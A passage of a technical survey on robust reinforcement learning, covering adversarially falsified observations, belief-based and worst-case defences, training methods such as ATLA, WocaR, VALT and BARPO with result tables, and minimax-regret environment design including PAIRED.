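With finitely many states and actions, some policy always attains this maximum, because the weighted sum is a single number that changes continuously with the policy's action probabilities. Han and colleagues also show that there may be no Nash equilibrium that holds from every state at once, for the same reason that there may be no policy that is best from every state.

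In the three-state example, the best memoryless policy depends heavily on how the starting states are weighted. If a run is equally likely to start in each state, the best policy is always to stay, which earns 66.7 on average. If every run starts in S1, always staying earns nothing, and the best policy instead moves with a probability of about 0.1 on every observation. This policy earns about 61 from S1 because it leaves fairly soon and then spends most of its steps staying, which earns reward in two of the three states. From S2, however, it earns only about 66, while always staying would earn 100. The starting distribution is therefore another assumption about deployment that can be wrong.

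### Swapping the ledges in the two-route problem

Now suppose that an adversary in the two-route problem can show ledge L as M and M as L but cannot disguise the fork. Let x be the probability that the agent goes left when it sees L, and y the probability that it goes left when it sees M. On the real ledge L, where left is correct, the adversary shows whichever observation makes left less likely. On M it shows whichever makes left more likely. Averaged over the two ledges, the agent gets

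−45 − 55 |x − y|.

An agent that trusts its observations has x = 1 and y = 0, and it gets −100. It does best on the ledges by setting x = y, which means ignoring the observation. Its probability of being right on one ledge then equals its probability of being wrong on the other, so it gets (10 − 100)/2 = −45 on average. More sophisticated policies cannot improve on this, because the adversary can show L on both ledges, which makes the observation uninformative. The road gives a reward of 5, so the agent should take it.

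An adversary that is harder to plan against does not necessarily do more damage. An attacker that replaces every action on the ledges does more harm than one that falsifies observations, because the agent gets −100 there whatever action it chooses, but it is easier to plan against. The agent still knows which ledge it is on, so a planner can work out the value of each ledge separately and then compare them with the road. Under false observations, the agent can't tell the ledges apart, so the planner has to make one decision for both.

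### Disguises that leave the right action unchanged

In both examples, the adversary can make the agent confuse states that need different actions. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Optimal Adversarial Robust Reinforcement Learning with Infinity Measurement Error*, study a version of the SA-MDP that prevents this by restricting B(s) to states with the same optimal action as s. The ordinary optimal policy then takes the right action whichever state in B(s) the agent observes, so it is also the best robust policy. It is deterministic and memoryless, and using it sacrifices no nominal performance.

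They argue that the states that break this condition are a negligible part of most complex tasks, and support this with experiments in which strong attacks on images usually left the optimal action unchanged. This is believable for Huang and colleagues' attacks on Atari games. Changing each pixel by a thousandth of its range does not hide where the ball is, so a perfect policy would play as before, and the damage comes from flaws in the trained network.

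The argument is weaker when an observation is a position or a speed and ε is large enough to matter. A car half a metre from a wall may need different steering from a car a metre away. As ε grows, more states lie within ε of a state where a different action is best. *Robust Reinforcement Learning on State Observations with Learned Optimal Adversary* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2021) therefore treats a fragile network and an intrinsically weak policy as separate problems. It illustrates the second with a small grid containing a target and several traps, where the policy is stored in a table, so no network is involved. The adversary may show the agent a cell next to its true one. The optimal policy reaches the target when observations are correct, but under the worst adversary it repeatedly runs into a trap and never arrives.

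### What the agent can learn from its history

The policies considered so far act only on the latest observation. That is enough in an ordinary MDP, but when the observation may be false, earlier observations and actions can help reveal the true state.

If the adversary's rule is fixed, the agent faces a partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP), a model in which the agent never sees the state itself, only an observation whose probability depends on the state. Optimal policies for POMDPs generally need memory. The adversary's problem is simpler, because against a fixed policy it faces an ordinary MDP. Policy iteration for the PR-MDP starts by finding the agent's best response to a fixed adversary, which is also an ordinary MDP problem, but in the SA-MDP that step requires solving a POMDP. When both sides can adapt, the result is a partially observable game.

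Zhang and colleagues took the adversary that was worst for the original memoryless policy in their grid with traps, kept it fixed, and used a POMDP solver to find a controller against it. The controller reached the target with almost no loss, using only eight memory states. Memory therefore recovered nearly all the lost performance in this test, but an adversary that adapts to the controller might do better.

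The benefit is even clearer in the three-state example. If every run starts in S1 and the agent knows this, it can ignore its observations, move once and then stay forever. It only has to remember whether it has moved. It earns 1 at every step, for a total of 100, whereas the best memoryless policy is worth about 61. If the start is equally likely to be any of the three states, memory does not help, because an adversary that always shows the same state gives the agent nothing to remember. The agent can still do no better than 66.7, assuming it does not see its rewards, which would reveal its position.

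### Narrowing down the true state

An agent that knows the adversary's budget and the environment's possible transitions can keep a list of the states it might be in. Sun and Zheng (2024), in *Belief-Enriched Pessimistic Q-Learning against Adversarial State Perturbations*, call this list a belief and update it in two stages:

1. After an action, replace the list with every state that the action could have reached from a state on it.
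2. After the next observation, delete every state that the adversary could not have disguised as that observation.

Suppose a robot is in a long corridor of numbered cells, and its position sensor can be wrong by one cell in either direction. The sensor reads 5, so the robot must be in cell 4, 5 or 6. The robot moves one cell to the right, so it must now be in 5, 6 or 7. If the sensor reads 5 again, the robot can't be in cell 7. After another move to the right, the possibilities are 6 and 7, and a third reading of 5 leaves only cell 6.

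The robot found its position because the sensor errors were inconsistent. If the readings had been 5, 6 and 7, three positions would have remained possible after each reading. An adversary that always adds 1 to the true position can therefore keep the robot uncertain indefinitely. A perfectly accurate sensor would also leave it uncertain, because the robot can't distinguish accurate readings from readings with a constant error.

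Sun and Zheng's agent handles the remaining uncertainty by maximin. For each action, it finds the lowest Q value over all the states in the belief, then picks the action whose lowest value is highest. Venkatesh, Sun and Zheng (2026), in *Pessimistic-Behavior / Greedy-Target Q-Learning against Adversarial State Perturbations*, tested how much of the protection comes from applying this rule during use and how much from training with it. They trained Q functions with and without a worst-case target, then ran each one with both the worst-case rule and the ordinary rule, which picks the action with the highest Q value for the observed state. Most of the protection came from using the worst-case rule during use in all three test environments: a grid, a continuous version of that grid, and balancing a pole on a cart. Training with a worst-case target added a smaller gain on the first grid and none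 that they could measure on the continuous one.

The agent therefore has to do the extra computation at every decision, even after training. The agent was also too cautious on the first grid when nobody was attacking, because its belief rarely narrowed to one state. The corridor shows why this can happen even with uncorrupted readings. The method also depends on knowing the budget. If the sensor can be off by two cells and the robot assumes one, it may remove its true position from the list.

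For larger tasks, a neural network can learn what to remember. Zhang and colleagues compared ordinary networks with LSTMs (long short-term memory networks), which carry information from one time step to the next. They trained both kinds with PPO, once in the usual way and once against an adversary that learned alongside the agent. The table shows the average return under the most damaging of six kinds of attack on observations.

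| Body | No memory, usual training | Memory, usual training | No memory, trained against an adversary | Memory, trained against an adversary |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 636 | 784 | 976 | 1,224 |
| Two-legged walker | 1,086 | 1,259 | 2,213 | 3,219 |
| Ant | −872 | −513 | 33 | 716 |
| Half-cheetah | −660 | −886 | 2,170 | 2,485 |

Memory without adversarial training helps little, and on the half-cheetah the policy with memory did worse. This makes sense because an agent trained only on true observations gains nothing from learning to check one against another. Among the policies trained against an adversary, those with memory did better on all four bodies, though on the half-cheetah the difference was small compared with the variation between runs.

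Giving a policy memory does not make the attacker's problem much harder. McMahan and colleagues show that if the memory is finite, the attacker can include the memory's contents in its own state and still has an MDP to solve. In *Robustness Analysis of POMDP Policies to Observation Perturbations*, Kraske, Ho and colleagues (2026) use a similar idea to help designers compute how far a sensor's error probabilities can drift before the worst-case value of a finished finite-memory policy falls below a chosen threshold.

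Their algorithm takes polynomial time if the errors may vary with the history of the run. If the errors must follow one fixed rule throughout, as with a sensor that has lost its calibration, the time can grow exponentially. Varying errors are easier to analyse because the adversary can choose the worst error separately for each combination of true state and memory. Under a fixed rule, it must apply the same error whenever a state recurs, so it can't make these choices independently, just as the agent can't choose actions independently for states that share an observation. A designer who expects a fixed fault can still use the faster calculation, because a policy that withstands varying errors of a given size also withstands fixed errors of that size.

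### The cost of computing a defence

Finding the best defence is far harder than finding the best attack. McMahan and colleagues prove that when the attacker can falsify observations, computing a defence is NP-hard, even if the designer accepts a policy within some fixed amount of the optimum and considers only policies that ignore past observations. No known algorithm solves an NP-hard problem in polynomial time, and most computer scientists believe none exists.

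The proof starts from any POMDP and rewrites it so that each state s produces one definite observation o(s). It then builds an SA-MDP in which B(s), the set of observations the adversary may show, contains only o(s). The adversary must show what the POMDP would have shown, so finding the best defence would also solve the POMDP, a problem already known to be NP-hard. The problem is therefore hard even when the adversary has no freedom, because the agent has to act without knowing its state.

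NP-hardness concerns the worst instances, and small or well-structured problems can still be easy, as the two-route problem was. The lava grid is another example. McMahan and colleagues tested their action attack on it and cut the undisturbed policy's value from 3 to −160. They also computed the best attack of two other kinds in the same two regions. False observations led the agent to step into lava itself and reduced the value to −100. Changing the agent's true position reduced it only to 0, because that attack can put the agent directly into lava, but the agent still sees where it is and walks straight out.

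Their planned defence extends the backward induction described for action attacks to attacks on the true state and the reward. The method has no guarantee against false observations. The policy still keeps its value of 3 against all of these attacks, including false observations, because it avoids both regions. An agent that had to cross one of the regions would not have this protection against false observations.

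## Training against false observations

No known algorithm finds the best defence against false observations efficiently, so designers use training methods that approximate it. The obvious method, attacking the agent's observations while it learns, failed badly in early experiments. Later methods penalise policies that react strongly to small observation errors, train an adversary alongside the agent, estimate worst-case values directly, or keep track of the states the agent might be in.

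### Learning from attacked observations

In 2020, Zhang and colleagues tried the obvious method, training a PPO agent on the simulated hopper while an attack altered its observations on either half or all of the training steps. An ordinary PPO policy earned a reward of 3,168 without attacks and 733 under the strongest of five attacks. The policy trained with attacks on half the steps earned 174 and 42, and the one trained with attacks on every step earned 6 and 4. This kind of failure is at least easy to notice, because the policy cannot do its task even without an attack.

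The attack was part of the problem. PPO's critic estimates the value of states rather than actions, so the attack showed the agent the permitted observation with the lowest estimated value. But an observation that resembles a bad state does not necessarily lead the agent to act badly. For example, a robot whose observations suggest it is falling may steady itself.

The method did little better on Atari games. The agent there was a deep Q-network (DQN), which estimates a Q value for each of a short list of actions and takes the action with the highest value. In Pong, where scores run from −21 to 21, an ordinary DQN scored 21 without an attack and −21 when an attack could change each pixel by one brightness level out of 255. Training with attacks on half the frames lowered the score without an attack to about 10 and left the score under attack at −21.

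### A penalty on sensitivity

Zhang and colleagues proposed a different approach, based on a bound on how much an attack can reduce the agent's expected return. An agent that receives the false observation ν(s) in state s behaves as if it had observed s accurately but followed another policy, π′(a | s) = π(a | ν(s)). The loss in return is therefore the difference in value between π and π′ in the same MDP, and it is small if the two policies choose nearly the same actions.

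The bound measures the difference between action choices by the total variation,

D(s, ŝ) = ½ Σ |π(a | s) − π(a | ŝ)|,

where the sum runs over actions. It is 0 if the agent responds to s and ŝ identically and 1 if it never takes the same action in both. Let D be the largest total variation over all states s and all false observations ŝ in B(s), and let R be the largest reward in absolute value. At any one step, the attack can change the expected reward by at most 2RD. The altered actions also lead to different states later on, and a standard result about pairs of similar policies limits that effect to 2RD · γ/(1 − γ)². Adding the two gives

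largest loss of value ≤ 2 [1 + γ/(1 − γ)²] · R · D.

The square in the denominator makes this number large. With γ = 0.99, an attack effectively has about 100 steps to mislead the agent, and each mistake can affect the reward from about 100 later steps. For R = 1, the constant in front of D is 19,802.

If rewards lie between 0 and 1, no policy can lose more than 100, so the bound gives no information once D exceeds 100/19,802, or about 0.005. With rewards between −1 and 1, the threshold is about 0.01. For a policy that adds Gaussian noise to its actions, the total variation reaches 0.005 when the average action moves by about one-eightieth of the noise's standard deviation. For a DQN, which always takes the action with the highest Q value, D is either 0 or 1, so the bound is useless if even one permitted error in any state changes the action.

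The bound therefore gives a reason to keep D small during training, but it does not certify the resulting policy. D cannot be measured directly during training because it is a maximum over all states, and the agent visits only some of them. The penalty replaces that maximum with a sum over the visited states.

For PPO, Zhang and colleagues also replace total variation with the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, another measure of the difference between two distributions. It is easier to compute, and the total variation is never more than the square root of half of it. If the policy draws its action from a Gaussian with mean μ(s) and the same covariance matrix Σ in every state, the penalty is

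½ Σₛ max over ŝ in B(s) of (μ(ŝ) − μ(s))ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (μ(ŝ) − μ(s)),

where Σₛ denotes the sum over visited states. This is the squared shift in the average action, measured relative to the noise. Training adds the penalty, multiplied by a weight κ, to the loss that PPO normally minimises.

For a DQN, the penalty concerns only which action comes out on top. Let a\* be the action with the highest Q value in the true state s. Each visited state contributes

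max { max over ŝ in B(s) and a ≠ a\* of [Q(ŝ, a) − Q(ŝ, a\*)], −c },

where c is a small positive constant. The inner expression is positive if some false observation makes another action look better than a\*. Once a\* leads by at least c under every permitted observation, the penalty has no further effect.

Both forms require a search for the worst ŝ at every visited state. In the PPO form, the penalty has zero gradient at ŝ = s, so ordinary gradient ascent from the true state doesn't move. Adding random noise to the steps solves this, but the search may still miss the worst observation and so underestimate the penalty. A convex relaxation instead replaces each nonlinear unit of the network with simpler bounds to compute an upper bound on the true maximum. On one graphics card, training an Atari agent took about 15 hours without the penalty, 40 with a gradient search and 50 with the relaxation.

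The improvement was large for its time. On the hopper, the noisy search raised the return under the strongest attack from 733 to 1,403. On the humanoid, a two-legged body with 376 numbers in each observation, the return rose from 884 to 6,074. In Pong, the penalised agents scored the maximum of 21 under attack. The two search methods gave different results in Freeway, where an ordinary DQN scored 34 undisturbed and 0 under attack. Agents trained with the gradient search scored 33.9 undisturbed and 23.7 under attack, while those trained with the more conservative relaxation scored 30 in both conditions.

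### Smooth policies that take the wrong route

A penalty on changes in action does not depend on how much reward a wrong action loses. In the two-route problem, suppose the adversary can swap the appearance of the two ledges, and training adds a penalty of κ times the total variation between the agent's responses to them. Without an attack, trusting the observation earns 10 on the ledges and ignoring it earns −45, so the agent keeps trusting it unless κ exceeds 55. If a wrong turn earned 8 instead of −100, ignoring the observation would earn 9, and any κ above 1 would make the agent ignore it.

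With κ = 20, the agent would ignore its observations when mistakes are almost harmless and act on them when mistakes are disastrous. It would also still choose the ledge at the fork, because the penalty is not part of the reward and the ledge yields a reward of 10 in undisturbed training. An adversary that swaps the ledges would then reduce the agent's reward to −100.

Raising κ does not reliably solve the problem. In 2021, Zhang and colleagues trained hopper policies with increasingly heavy penalties, but none did as well under the strongest attack as policies trained against a learned adversary. With the heaviest penalty, κ = 1, the return without any disturbance fell to 1,436, from 3,705 for the penalised policy in their main comparison. The weakness is also hard to detect without a strong attack. On the two-legged walker, a penalised policy earned 4,867 under random noise but 2,908 under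 an adversary trained specifically against it.

### Training an adversary alongside the agent

The 2021 method, alternating training with learned adversaries (ATLA), uses the fact that the worst adversary for a fixed policy is the solution of an ordinary MDP. Each round has two stages:

1. With the agent fixed, PPO trains the adversary on this MDP. The adversary outputs a change to the observation, and the program clips any change that exceeds the budget.
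2. With the adversary fixed, the agent acts on the false observations, and PPO updates the agent.

The agent must also learn from the false observations. When Zhang and colleagues put the true states into its training data instead, performance dropped. Unlike the penalty, this procedure exposes the agent to the harm an attack does over the whole run, so it can learn to avoid places where a wrong observation would be dangerous.

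The method needs roughly twice as much experience, because the agent and the adversary each learn from their own runs. Training can also cycle. In the two-route problem, an adversary that always swaps the ledges teaches the agent to do the opposite of what it sees, which earns 10 again. The adversary's best reply is to stop swapping, and the agent's is then to trust its observations. If each fully adapts to the other in turn, the agent never learns to take the road. It would learn this from an adversary that swapped the ledges at random half the time, because no way of interpreting the observation would then earn more than −45 on average. ATLA takes small steps, which makes such cycles less extreme but does not rule them out.

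ATLA can also train policies with LSTM memory, with or without the smoothness penalty. Zhang and colleagues trained 21 agents per method and reported the one with median robustness. Each cell below shows that agent's return without an attack, followed by its return under the most damaging of the six attacks.

| Body | Plain PPO | Penalty only | Learned adversary and memory | Learned adversary, memory and penalty |
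|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 3,167 / 636 | 3,705 / 1,076 | 3,487 / 1,224 | 3,291 / 1,772 |
| Two-legged walker | 4,472 / 1,086 | 4,487 / 2,908 | 3,920 / 3,219 | 3,842 / 3,239 |
| Ant | 5,687 / −872 | 4,292 / 2,511 | 5,612 / 716 | 5,359 / 3,765 |
| Half-cheetah | 7,117 / −660 | 3,632 / 3,028 | 5,766 / 2,485 | 6,157 / 4,806 |

Combining the penalty with the learned adversary gave the highest return under attack on all four bodies, though the lead on the walker was negligible. This fits Zhang and colleagues' distinction between a fragile network, which the penalty addresses, and a weak policy, which the learned adversary addresses.

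Without the penalty, the learned adversary was of little use on the ant. Each ant observation contains 111 numbers, compared with 11 for the hopper, so the adversary has far more possible errors to search and may never have found the worst ones during training. The training curves don't show this failure because they measure only how the agent copes with the adversary it trained against. The failure appears when a new adversary trains against the finished policy.

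### Estimating the worst case without a learned attacker

A critic can also learn worst-case values from the agent's ordinary experience. Nakanishi, Kubo and colleagues (2025), in *Off-Policy Actor-Critic for Adversarial Observation Robustness*, describe and test a 2022 method of this kind, worst-case-aware robust reinforcement learning (WocaR). It first uses a convex relaxation to work out which actions a false observation could provoke in the next state s′. If A(s′) is that set, the training target for the worst-case critic is

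r(s, a) + γ · min over a′ in A(s′) of Q_worst(s′, a′).

Training then adjusts the policy to increase a weighted average of the ordinary value and this worst-case value, while also applying a version of the smoothness penalty. In the two-route problem, an agent that trusts its observations has an ordinary value of 10 on the ledge and a worst-case value of −100. If the worst case has weight w, the average is 10 − 110w, and the agent prefers the road once w exceeds 1/22.

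WocaR needs no extra runs for an adversary, but its results depend on how good two approximations are. A loose relaxation puts actions in A(s′) that no permitted observation could cause, which makes the agent too cautious. A poor search for the minimum makes it too confident. On the two-legged walker, WocaR with PPO scored 3,791 under the worst of the attacks that Nakanishi and colleagues tried, more than any other PPO method tested. It trained for 2 million steps, while the others trained for 5 or 10 million. On the ant, its score fell to −637. Li, Lv and colleagues (2025) measured 1,830 for WocaR on the ant with the same perturbation budget in *On the Tension between Optimality and Adversarial Robustness in Policy Optimization*, so a single set of results doesn't reliably show how well the method works.

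Nakanishi and colleagues' own method, virtual alternating training (VALT), calculates the adversary from the agent's critic. In state s, showing ŝ is worth

−Σ π(a | ŝ) Q(s, a)

to the adversary, where the sum runs over the agent's actions. The agent's critic therefore already contains what the adversary would otherwise have to learn from runs of its own. They prove that the two players' value functions converge to the same numbers with opposite signs, provided the critic assumes that the adversary will continue to interfere.

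This makes it possible to use an off-policy algorithm, which learns from stored experience gathered by earlier versions of the agent. A learned adversary is hard to combine with such algorithms because training it requires fresh runs against the current agent, which keeps changing. VALT builds on soft actor-critic (SAC), an off-policy algorithm that also rewards the agent for keeping its actions varied.

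The calculated adversary shows the worst observation only some of the time. In one version, VALT-SOFT, it shows observation ŝ with probability proportional to exp(−V(s, ŝ)/τ), where V(s, ŝ) is the value of acting on ŝ in state s. A small τ concentrates the probability on the most harmful observations, and a large τ makes all permitted observations about equally likely. In the other version, VALT-EPS, the adversary has a fixed probability of showing the worst observation that a gradient search can find, and otherwise picks a permitted observation at random.

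The next table lists, for each SAC-based method, the median agent's undisturbed return and its lowest return under any attack. Most of the defended agents also used the smoothness penalty.

| Body | Plain SAC | Penalty only | Learned adversary | VALT-EPS | VALT-SOFT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 3,199 / 2,979 | 3,237 / 2,947 | 3,359 / 3,198 | 3,297 / 3,212 | 3,228 / 2,986 |
| Two-legged walker | 5,866 / 337 | 5,840 / 5,180 | 3,493 / 1,343 | 5,901 / 3,442 | 5,604 / 4,981 |
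| Ant | 6,583 / −1,953 | 6,790 / 68 | 6,351 / −354 | 6,332 / 1,487 | 6,719 / 2,757 |
| Half-cheetah | 10,985 / −51 | 6,350 / 2,026 | 7,487 / 1,823 | 6,027 / 4,647 | 5,881 / 3,584 |

VALT used between 0.5 and 3 million steps per task, whereas ATLA with PPO used 10 to 20 million. Much of this difference comes from SAC itself, since plain SAC needed no more steps than VALT. The gain in robustness is clearest on the half-cheetah, where VALT-EPS also beat every PPO-based method. Elsewhere the simple penalty remains competitive. On the walker, it did best among the SAC-based methods. On the ant, a PPO policy trained with the penalty scored 3,196, more than either version of VALT, but it took 10 million steps instead of 3 million.

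On the hopper, the choice of learning algorithm mattered more than the defence. Under the worst attack, SAC without a defence scored 2,979, while PPO scored 871 without a defence and 1,806 with the best one.

Training SAC against a learned adversary worked surprisingly badly, even though it used 5 to 10 million more steps than VALT. Nakanishi and colleagues suggest that the agent and adversary rarely reach an equilibrium because their learning speeds have to stay balanced, and that a partly random adversary makes the problem smoother. They also found that too much exposure to attacks spoils training. On the ant task, VALT-SOFT collapsed when the agent collected all its experience under attack. An even mixture of attacked and accurate observations generally worked well.

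### Training an agent that keeps a belief

Venkatesh and colleagues traced most of a belief-based agent's protection to its use of the worst-case rule when deployed, rather than to its training. Their comparison used pessimistic-behaviour, greedy-target Q-learning (PB-GT). During training, the agent faces attacks and chooses actions by the worst-case rule, but updates its Q values with the ordinary target. When deployed, it normally drops the belief and takes the action with the highest Q value.

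Their simplest test was a 5 × 5 grid with a reward of −1 for each step, +10 for reaching a gold cell and −10 for hitting a bomb. Episodes last at most 1,000 steps. The attacker can report a neighbouring cell as the agent's position. The table gives average returns over 500 training runs. The last column uses each trained agent's lowest return across 21 learned attackers and the undisturbed case.

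| Target in training | Rule in use | Undisturbed | Lowest of 22 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, no attacks | Ordinary | 7 | −969 |
| Ordinary, attacked data (PB-GT) | Ordinary | 7 | −950 |
| Ordinary, attacked data (PB-GT) | Worst-case | −732 | −848 |
| Worst-case | Ordinary | −15 | −976 |
| Worst-case | Worst-case | −687 | −744 |

PB-GT with the ordinary rule was hardly more robust than ordinary Q-learning, which helps explain why earlier attempts to train on attacked data failed. The ordinary target uses the true states, which are available in a simulator, so training moves toward the same Q values regardless of who chose the observations. Attacks change how often the agent visits each state, but the agent does not learn from them that an observation may be false.

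The full worst-case method performs very poorly on this grid even without an attacker. Its undisturbed return was −687, lower than the −612 that an ordinary agent earned against attackers trained specifically on ordinary policies. Even with accurate observations, the belief contained between three and four cells on average, and near the bomb every direction looked dangerous for at least one of them. About 70% of undisturbed runs continued until the step limit. The agent did better against attackers trained on its own policy, with a return of −435, partly because their inconsistent errors narrowed the belief to about two and a half cells.

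Such a small grid exaggerates the problem, since an error of one cell is large relative to the map. On a continuous version with smaller errors, the worst-case agent earned 3.7 undisturbed, close to the ordinary agent's 4.1. Under an attack designed for each agent, it earned 2.0 while the ordinary agent earned −20.8. Much of this protection came from using the history to narrow down the possible states. An agent that considered every state compatible with the latest observation alone earned −26.0 under attack and did poorly even when undisturbed.

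On CartPole, where the agent balances a pole for up to 500 steps, the worst-case agent and the ordinary agent both averaged the full 500 without disturbance. Under random noise, the worst-case agent averaged 484 steps and the ordinary agent 291, though the worst-case agent did worse in one of the five training runs. PB-GT averaged 418 steps without disturbance and 131 under noise.

In these last two tasks, the agent updated its belief with the true equations of motion. A real robot would need a model accurate enough to keep its true state in the belief. Venkatesh and colleagues suggest, but have not tested, using the worst-case rule only when the belief is large or the best two actions have similar Q values. This might avoid some needless caution.

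### The price in nominal performance

Making a policy robust can reduce its nominal performance, and the size of the loss varies greatly between methods and experiments. The table shows the change in seven comparisons between an ordinary policy and a defended one.

| Defence and body | Source | Ordinary | Defended | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Penalty with DDPG, walker | Zhang and colleagues, 2020 | 1,870 | 4,540 | +143% |
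| Penalty with PPO, humanoid | Zhang and colleagues, 2020 | 5,271 | 6,624 | +26% |
| Penalty with SAC, ant | Nakanishi and colleagues | 6,583 | 6,790 | +3% |
| Penalty with PPO, half-cheetah | Li and colleagues | 5,048 | 4,780 | −5% |
| Penalty with SAC, half-cheetah | Nakanishi and colleagues | 10,985 | 6,350 | −42% |
| Penalty with PPO, half-cheetah | Zhang and colleagues, 2021 | 7,117 | 3,632 | −49% |
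| Worst-case training with PPO, half-cheetah | Li and colleagues | 5,048 | 1,412 | −72% |

The largest gains occurred where ordinary training did poorly. DDPG earned 1,870 on the walker, where SAC reaches 5,866. On the humanoid, PPO earned only about 2,000 with its published settings, and Zhang and colleagues had to retune it to reach about 5,000. Penalised agents did well with both sets of settings, and the advantage held over at least 15 training runs, so it was not luck. The penalty seems to have made a difficult task easier to learn. On the half-cheetah, the large losses appear in the experiments with the strongest ordinary policies. The penalty may stop the agent from using fast, delicate movements that depend on accurate observations.

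Li and colleagues offer an explanation for the return lost in direct worst-case training, where the agent maximises its value against the strongest adversary the method can find. They assume that no permitted false observation changes the optimal action, so robustness should in theory not reduce the undisturbed return. In their experiments, worst-case training nevertheless reduced it by 32% on the hopper, 56% on the walker, 68% on the ant and 72% on the half-cheetah. The training did protect the policies, for example raising the ant's lowest return under attack from −3,107 to 1,648.

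Their explanation is that training gets stuck, because gradient methods improve a policy in small steps and stop when no small change helps. The strongest adversary sharply lowers the value of every fragile policy, so getting from a mediocre robust policy to a good one may require passing through policies that perform terribly during training. In an example with two states and two actions, about a third of the starting policies ended at a poor robust policy for this reason. Showing that the same thing happens in a large network is harder, because nobody can map all the policies.

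The proposed remedy, bilevel adversarially robust policy optimization (BARPO), trains the agent against the false observation that changes its action probabilities most, as measured by KL divergence, instead of the one that harms it most. The search is the same as in the smoothness penalty, but the agent learns from the return it earns under that observation and is not penalized for the change in its action probabilities. Training against this weaker adversary raised undisturbed returns by 75% to 156% over direct worst-case training. It also raised the lowest attacked returns, by 4% on the hopper and by 61% to 209% on the other bodies. These results support the paper's explanation, because a change of adversary should not have raised both returns if the lost performance were an unavoidable consequence of robustness.

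The full version also mixes in some ordinary training. Li and colleagues trained 17 agents per method and reported the median. On the walker, the full version scored 4,732 undisturbed and 2,699 under the worst attack. Plain PPO scored 4,662 and 336, and agents trained with the smoothness penalty scored 4,875 and 997. On the half-cheetah, the full version scored 4,837 undisturbed and 3,181 under the worst attack, while plain PPO scored 5,048 and −213.

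These results show that a defended policy can score almost as well as one trained with ordinary PPO. The loss in reward relative to the best ordinary policy is still unclear, since plain SAC scored 10,985 on the half-cheetah and no defended policy in these experiments came close.

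## Training against generated environments

A policy that withstands wrong actions and false observations can still fail in an unfamiliar environment. In unsupervised environment design, the adversary builds the environments that the agent trains in. Dennis and colleagues, who introduced the term, start from an environment with free parameters, such as the positions of the walls in a maze. Each setting of the parameters gives one level. The designer chooses which parameters can vary and by how much, and the adversary picks the levels, so the designer does not have to specify how often each level occurs.

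What the agent learns depends heavily on the adversary's objective. An adversary that minimises the agent's return leads to a maximin policy, and one that maximises the agent's regret leads to a minimax regret policy. The usual baseline is domain randomization, which draws levels at random without an adversary.

### Random levels and impossible levels

Random levels seldom contain the structure that makes a task difficult; walls scattered over a grid, for example, almost never form a long corridor. They also do little to correct a mistake that matters only on rare levels. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a mouse that searches mazes for cheese. Suppose finding the cheese earns a reward of 1, and the cheese is in the top-left corner in 99% of the mazes. A mouse that always runs to that corner is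 within 0.01 of the best average return, so training may settle on this behaviour. An adversary that maximises regret would keep moving the cheese until the mouse learned to look for it. In the paper's grid-world experiments, regret-based training prevented such mistakes better than random levels did, though not in every case.

An adversary that designs mazes to minimise return can simply wall off the goal. Every policy then gets a return of 0, so the agent learns nothing. The maximin objective is also at fault. If any permitted level gives every policy a return of 0 and no return is negative, all policies have the same worst-case value and maximin cannot rank them.

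The designer can avoid this by restricting the levels. Wang and Liu (2025), in *Towards Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning against Environmental State Perturbation*, train agents for a cooking game in which the adversary rearranges the kitchen before the run. The adversary may put an onion or a dish on an empty counter, or onions in an empty pot. It can make up to a fixed number of changes, and the result must be a state that ordinary play could reach. Training can still stall if the agent earns no reward in the altered kitchens, so Wang and Liu first use supervised learning to teach it to act there roughly as it would in the normal kitchen, then continue with reinforcement learning. This approach works when the designer knows which changes leave the task feasible.

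Rewarding the adversary for the agent's regret removes its incentive to build impossible levels, without requiring knowledge of which levels are solvable. On an impossible level, the best achievable value and the agent's value are both 0, so the regret is 0. The adversary gains more from any solvable level on which the agent fails.

Dennis and colleagues turn this into a theorem about tasks where the returns for success lie in one band and those for failure in a lower one, with a gap between them wider than either band. If some policy succeeds on every solvable level, then every minimax-regret policy does too. A policy that succeeds wherever possible has a regret smaller than the gap on every level, because its return always lies in the same band as the best achievable one. Failing on a solvable level gives a regret at least as large as the gap, so a policy that does this cannot minimise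 the maximum regret.

Their example has five levels and six policies. One policy earns 75 on every level. Each of the other five earns 0 on a different level and 100 on the remaining four. A score of 75 counts as success. With random levels, each of these five specialists averages 80 and looks better than the reliable policy. Minimax regret selects the reliable policy because its worst-case regret is 25, compared with 100 for each specialist. But the argument covers only policies that do not randomize. An agent that picked one of the five specialists at random before each run would average 80 on every level. Its regret would be 20, lower than the reliable policy's, even though it would fail in one run out of five.

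### The closed ledge

Suppose the ledge in the two-route problem may be closed, in which case it yields −100 whatever the agent does there. The problem now has two levels, open and closed. The best achievable value is 10 on the open level and 5 on the closed one, where the agent takes the road.

If the agent cannot see at the fork whether the ledge is closed, maximin always takes the road, because any probability q of taking the ledge lowers the value on the closed level to 5 − 105q. The regret depends on q as follows:

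- On the open level, the agent earns 5 + 5q out of a possible 10, for a regret of 5(1 − q).
- On the closed level, it earns 5 − 105q out of a possible 5, for a regret of 105q.

The larger of the two is smallest when they are equal, at q = 1/22, where both are about 4.77. In equilibrium, the adversary closes the ledge in one run out of 22. The road and the ledge then both have an average return of 5, so the agent cannot gain by changing q.

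The minimax-regret policy is a poor choice if a fall would wreck the robot. Always taking the road has a maximum regret of 5, and the minimax-regret policy lowers this by only 0.23. On the closed level, however, it steps onto the closed ledge in one in 22 runs and gets −100. This can happen because minimising regret does not limit how low the return can go.

If the agent can see whether the ledge is closed, it can take the ledge when it is open and the road otherwise, with a regret of 0 on both levels. Maximin does not require this policy, since always taking the road has the same worst-case value of 5. An adversary that minimised return would also close the ledge in every run, so the agent would never practise on the open ledge.

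Regret can also make training focus less on levels with the outcomes a designer fears most. A level where the agent earns 20 out of a possible 40 has a regret of 20, twice that of a level where it earns −100 and could have earned −90.

### PAIRED step by step

Computing regret requires the best achievable value on each level, which the designer rarely knows. Dennis and colleagues estimate it with a second agent. Their method, PAIRED (protagonist antagonist induced regret environment design), trains three networks. The protagonist is the agent the designer intends to use, the antagonist is its rival, and the adversary builds the levels. Each round has four steps:

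1. The adversary builds a level. In the maze experiments it places the agent, then the goal, then up to 50 wall blocks on a 13 × 13 grid.
2. The protagonist and the antagonist each play several runs on that level.
3. The program estimates the regret as the antagonist's highest return minus the protagonist's average return.
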